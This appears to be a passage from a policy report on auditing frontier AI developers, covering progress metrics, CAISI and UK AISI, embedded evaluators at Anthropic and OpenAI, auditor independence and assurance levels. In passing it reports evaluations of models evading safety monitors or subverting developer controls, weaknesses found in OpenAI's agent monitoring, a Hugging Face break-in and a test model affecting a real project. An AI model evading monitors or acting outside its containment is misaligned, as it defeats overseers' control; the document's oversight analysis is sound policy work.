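Kaplan proposes combining a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Embedded outside auditors would verify the figures for internal models. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the share of AI research that AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. No single measure would have to determine a model's tier, but a law would still need to specify what happens when the measures point to different tiers.

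Regular review is the easiest improvement to write into law, and California already requires one every year from 2027. But annual reviews may soon be too slow, because on OpenAI's loss measure, one year at the current rate brings as much progress as seven years did before. The law could instead require regulators to reconsider the threshold whenever a new model clearly departs from the trend.

The measures seem good enough to identify the few companies that need close attention, but too weak to place a borderline model in a tier with much confidence. For borderline models, the burden of proof matters more than the exact threshold. OpenAI took the cautious approach in its August announcement about Astra, reporting that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. If regulators did the same, uncertainty would lead to more safeguards. But as models reach the top scores on existing tests,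 nobody may be able to rule out dangerous capability in any new frontier model. Every new frontier model would then go into the top tier until someone built a harder test.

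## Can auditors and public bodies check what developers say?

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the confidential version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. Outsiders know about the difference because METR read both versions. METR calculated from figures in the confidential version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

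METR could do this because it had the private report and understood the numbers in it. Anyone who wants to check a developer's claims needs that kind of access and skill, as well as independence from the company and freedom to publish the result. Someone must also be obliged to act on a bad finding, or the company can ignore it.

Auditors need access early enough to catch problems. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for instance on whether its monitors cover every internal deployment. Apollo wants to do this work itself and so has an interest in the argument, but OpenAI's own account of the incident supports it.

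Skill is harder to supply quickly. METR's study of research at Anthropic that autumn covered one risk at one company and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of evaluators.

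### What CAISI and the UK AISI can do

CAISI cannot make a developer hand over a model, so its tests depend on voluntary agreements. It also lost its director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), became acting director, as Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Some of its staff were reporting to the White House.

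That last arrangement affects CAISI's independence. Unlike a private evaluator, CAISI does not need a developer's fees, but an administration that wants a company to succeed or suffer could pressure the people testing that company's models. If CAISI published its methods and results, outsiders could at least look for signs of such pressure.

Congress has considered making CAISI permanent. In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, and lawmakers also wanted to authorize funding for it (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), a bipartisan bill from February, would give CAISI a long list of tasks but have it assess AI systems with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". That bill would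 make CAISI's position more secure but would not expand its access, because developers could still refuse to share their models.

The UK AISI is much larger than CAISI, its US counterpart. By 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Congress had provided up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024, roughly an eighth of the UK institute's annual funding. The British government gave its institute no legal powers over developers, so it too relies on their consent. But it has the skill to run demanding tests, and it publishes research under its own name.

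Demanding tests carry their own risks. In July 2026 one of the UK AISI's tests of an Anthropic model affected a real software project. Bot Mutiny reports that the institute says its investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm. A public body that gives a strong model room to act faces the same containment problem as the developer, so someone ought to check its precautions too.

The EU's AI Office has the strongest legal position of the public bodies that test or supervise frontier models, because it can evaluate a model without the developer's consent. It gets some of its expertise from outside, including technical assistance from METR, which is also a partner of the UK AISI. Sharing scarce experts is sensible, but a mistake in METR's methods could affect both a company's report and an official assessment of the same company.

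### Voluntary testing under the June order

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a separate route for testing models before release. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes two steps. Officials first develop a classified benchmark against which companies may assess their models' cyber capabilities, and the results determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers of those models can then join a voluntary framework that gives the government early access, so that trusted partners can strengthen their defences before general release. The order allows up to 30 days for this and states that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing or clearance before release.

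The benchmark measures hacking ability. If a new model were mediocre at finding software flaws but could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the order's test would give officials no reason to cover it. They might still learn of the danger if the developer had a separate agreement with CAISI.

The design makes some sense for cyber defence. A bank or power company that gets a month with a strong model can find and fix some of its own security flaws before attackers use the same model to look for them. But the design is a weak way to check what a developer says, because the benchmark is classified, the framework remains unpublished, and the order does not require anyone to act on a bad result. A company could tell customers that its model had been through government review, and they would have no way to find out how the model did.

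### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators in since September, on different terms. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement that gives six METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. The company compares the evaluators to the examiners who work inside large banks. Unlike METR, which is there by invitation, bank examiners are public officials who can demand records by law, and the agency that employs them can order a bank to change its practices.

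OpenAI announced four embedded assessors on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols on scope, disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, but each group has its own task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks across development, with employee-like access | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions |
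| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their developer's controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably also a test of its monitors | Independent publication, subject to redactions and possible delays |
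| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Own report, but no results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Some findings; mainly serves OpenAI's researchers |

Sam Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, says it does not have such access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work from early December with a handful of models, including at least one unreleased OpenAI model. Transluce's staff can read the models' raw written reasoning and many records from past training runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends.

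The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce found that OpenAI's evaluations had missed deception in an unreleased model that was already writing much of the company's code, the public would not hear of it. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board would still receive the complete, unredacted findings. The directors could then press the company to fix the problem, which is more than most outside evaluations have achieved, but outsiders could not tell whether they had done so.

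Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The main constraint is on the team's conversations with staff. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

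In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These complaints are serious. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, the OpenAI staff who knew about the models' message board were not leading the response, and a list of approved contacts drawn up in advance might well have left them out. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

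Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four groups chosen and is glad that OpenAI invited them voluntarily, but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. He thinks Goodfire's part looks much like contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The possibility that OpenAI might still buy Goodfire complicates its independence as an evaluator, even though it has already refused once.

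METR has more freedom over the scope of its work at Anthropic than anyone has at OpenAI. But its first big study at Anthropic shows that the two companies are closer on redaction than their announcements suggest.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR investigated whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and by how much. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, its staff interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI tools. They also saw employee surveys, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

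They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain about this estimate and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) led with the simpler claim that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

The main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its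 rivals' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Its rough guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace doubled, other changes alone would have raised it by about 20%. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but researchers told METR of "signs of life".

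These numbers fall on both sides of the doubling that Anthropic's policy sets as its threshold, so the evidence behind them matters. METR writes that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers speed up. METR published a table of the evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

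Anthropic has a reasonable case for the redactions. A list of the techniques that doubled its pace would help its competitors and might accelerate the whole field. But the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question more than would be ideal, as METR acknowledges. Redactions need not be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of four developers, says that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. That study was about misaligned agents inside the companies, a subject that involves fewer trade secrets than how a lab makes progress.

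METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic removed that check from the scope halfway through, before METR had reached a conclusion. No law required Anthropic to continue it. A regulator would need this information to enforce a rule on how companies divide their computing power.

### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He says METR has too few people, and that any authority it has over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic likes. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. He thinks the standards that apply to accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

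METR took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn study but accepted free use of the company's models. One team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR has also pointed out that it could lose access in future if it criticizes redactions. Disclosing these conflicts doesn't remove them, though few evaluators are so open about them.

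The record so far is better than Gyges's argument would predict, since METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic that a captive evaluator would be very unlikely to publish. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR wrote that models Anthropic had placed below its warning threshold had plausibly crossed it.

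In both reviews METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low. In May it gave separate grounds for this, including its own tests of the model. A sceptic could see the agreement as deference, but Anthropic may have been right for reasons it had failed to show.

Auditors' lack of authority is harder to answer. Five days after METR's November reviews, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. The reviews may have influenced Anthropic, though it was also looking at newer data, and nothing required it to respond to them. At OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's internal agents, as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected live systems. Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this, so the public must again take the developer's word on whether the patches worked,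 which is the part that matters most to safety.

### Who counts as an auditor

Under the White House accord, six companies must hire an outside auditor or evaluator by 31 December. The accord does not specify who qualifies, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it is judging, or agree a scope that leaves out the largest risks. Customers might mistake a pass on a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole system.

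Avani Desai's objection is correct, although she runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter qualifications would send work to firms like hers. The accord lacks the definitions, and accounting has already had the kind of failure she describes. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other services to it. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors of public companies from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect the auditors.

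Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation. They have also published a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers can tell how much confidence a favourable audit report deserves. The group's cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What the audit could still miss | Rough cost |
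|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, with and without filters; a few confidential documents | Any deliberate concealment; practice that differs from the documents | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Safety cases, records of computing use, past incidents; staff interviews | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
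| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and training data; authority to examine any decision | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several separate teams | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they thought companies could reach AAL-1 immediately and AAL-2 by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They recommended starting with AAL-1 for all frontier AI and soon moving the leading companies to AAL-2.

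METR's autumn study comes closest to AAL-2. It lasted months and drew on interviews and internal records, but it covered only one question and dropped a check on computing power of the kind AAL-2 is supposed to include. Transluce's six-week audit is nearer to AAL-1. Neither would reliably catch a developer that set out to deceive. That may be acceptable when a company has volunteered for the audit and has little reason to lie, but it would be much less acceptable if rivals had agreed to slow down together and each wanted to know that the others were not cheating. Brundage and colleagues intend AAL-4 for such cases, including a possible agreement between the United States and China.

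The main obstacle to auditing is that far fewer people can do the work than there are companies able to pay them. Money is less of a problem, since even $5 million a year would be only 1% of revenue for the smallest developer with full duties under the state laws.

California has considered two ways to decide who may audit. SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general designate private organizations to certify that developers were managing risk properly. In the original version, certification would have helped a developer defend itself against lawsuits over harm its AI had caused. AB 1405, a more modest bill from Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have made auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Neither bill became law that year.

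SB 813 would have given companies a strong reason to seek certification, but an equally strong reason to choose the most lenient certifier, since a lenient certificate would have been as useful in court as a strict one. To prevent this, the attorney general would have had to notice the leniency and withdraw the certifier's designation. AB 1405 would have avoided that problem because an auditor's enrolment gave the developer no legal protection. But an auditor's presence on a public list is little evidence of its quality. The federal FRONTIER Act would go further by licensing the organizations that judge the largest developers' safeguards.

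### Who chooses and pays

Under most of these schemes the developer still picks its checker. In September Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting firm, to lead a second programme of embedded evaluation. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Anthropic's minimum share alone would average $200 million a year, about twice what Khan took the Obernolte–Trahan draft to imply for CAISI. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI. As Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better.

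There is good experimental evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor, though it comes from factories. Some industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have to submit a yearly pollution audit, and they traditionally chose and paid the auditor themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test different rules. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to the new rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones.

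Under the new rules, each plant was assigned an auditor at random, and auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technical staff revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, while repeat measurements put the share at 59%. Many reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the plant did not pay them. The misreporting was therefore due mostly to the rules, and much less to a few dishonest firms.

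The plants then polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Honest audits helped because a regulator that could penalize plants was reading them. The regulator concentrated its penalties on extreme violations, so most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements or the central fee. AI risks are also harder to check than smoke. A second technician can measure emissions from the same chimney a few weeks later and compare the readings, but nobody can measure the chance that a model will contribute to a pandemic. Frontier evaluators may also care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did, because they are few and publish under their own names.

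Anthropic's policy framework includes part of the Gujarat design. It suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and sometimes assign them to developers. The ratings would resemble Gujarat's repeat measurements if the agency based them on rechecked work rather than reputation. Assignment would stop a developer from picking a lenient evaluator, but if it happens only sometimes, evaluators will still have a reason to please developers that can usually choose. The framework bars evaluators from having a financial interest in the developer, but an evaluator that owns no shares still has a motive to be lenient if it hopes for next year's contract. Paying evaluators from a common fund, which Anthropic says it would prefer, addresses that motive directly.

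Rechecking is feasible for much of AI evaluation. Suppose an evaluator reports 30 test results, five of them wrong, and a second team repeats six tests chosen at random. The second team has about a 70% chance of picking at least one of the wrong results. This kind of check could not settle a dispute about overall risk, but it would catch errors like the missing survey answer that Anthropic counted as a "no".

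Random assignment is harder when so few firms can assess a frontier model. If there are only four, and a developer has already employed two of them as consultants, the regulator can choose only between the other two. Regulators could begin with central payment and rechecking, which work even with one qualified evaluator, and assign evaluators at random once there are more of them. Gujarat's regulator could also order a plant to close, whereas under present American law no official could order a developer to fix a frontier model that an evaluator found dangerous.
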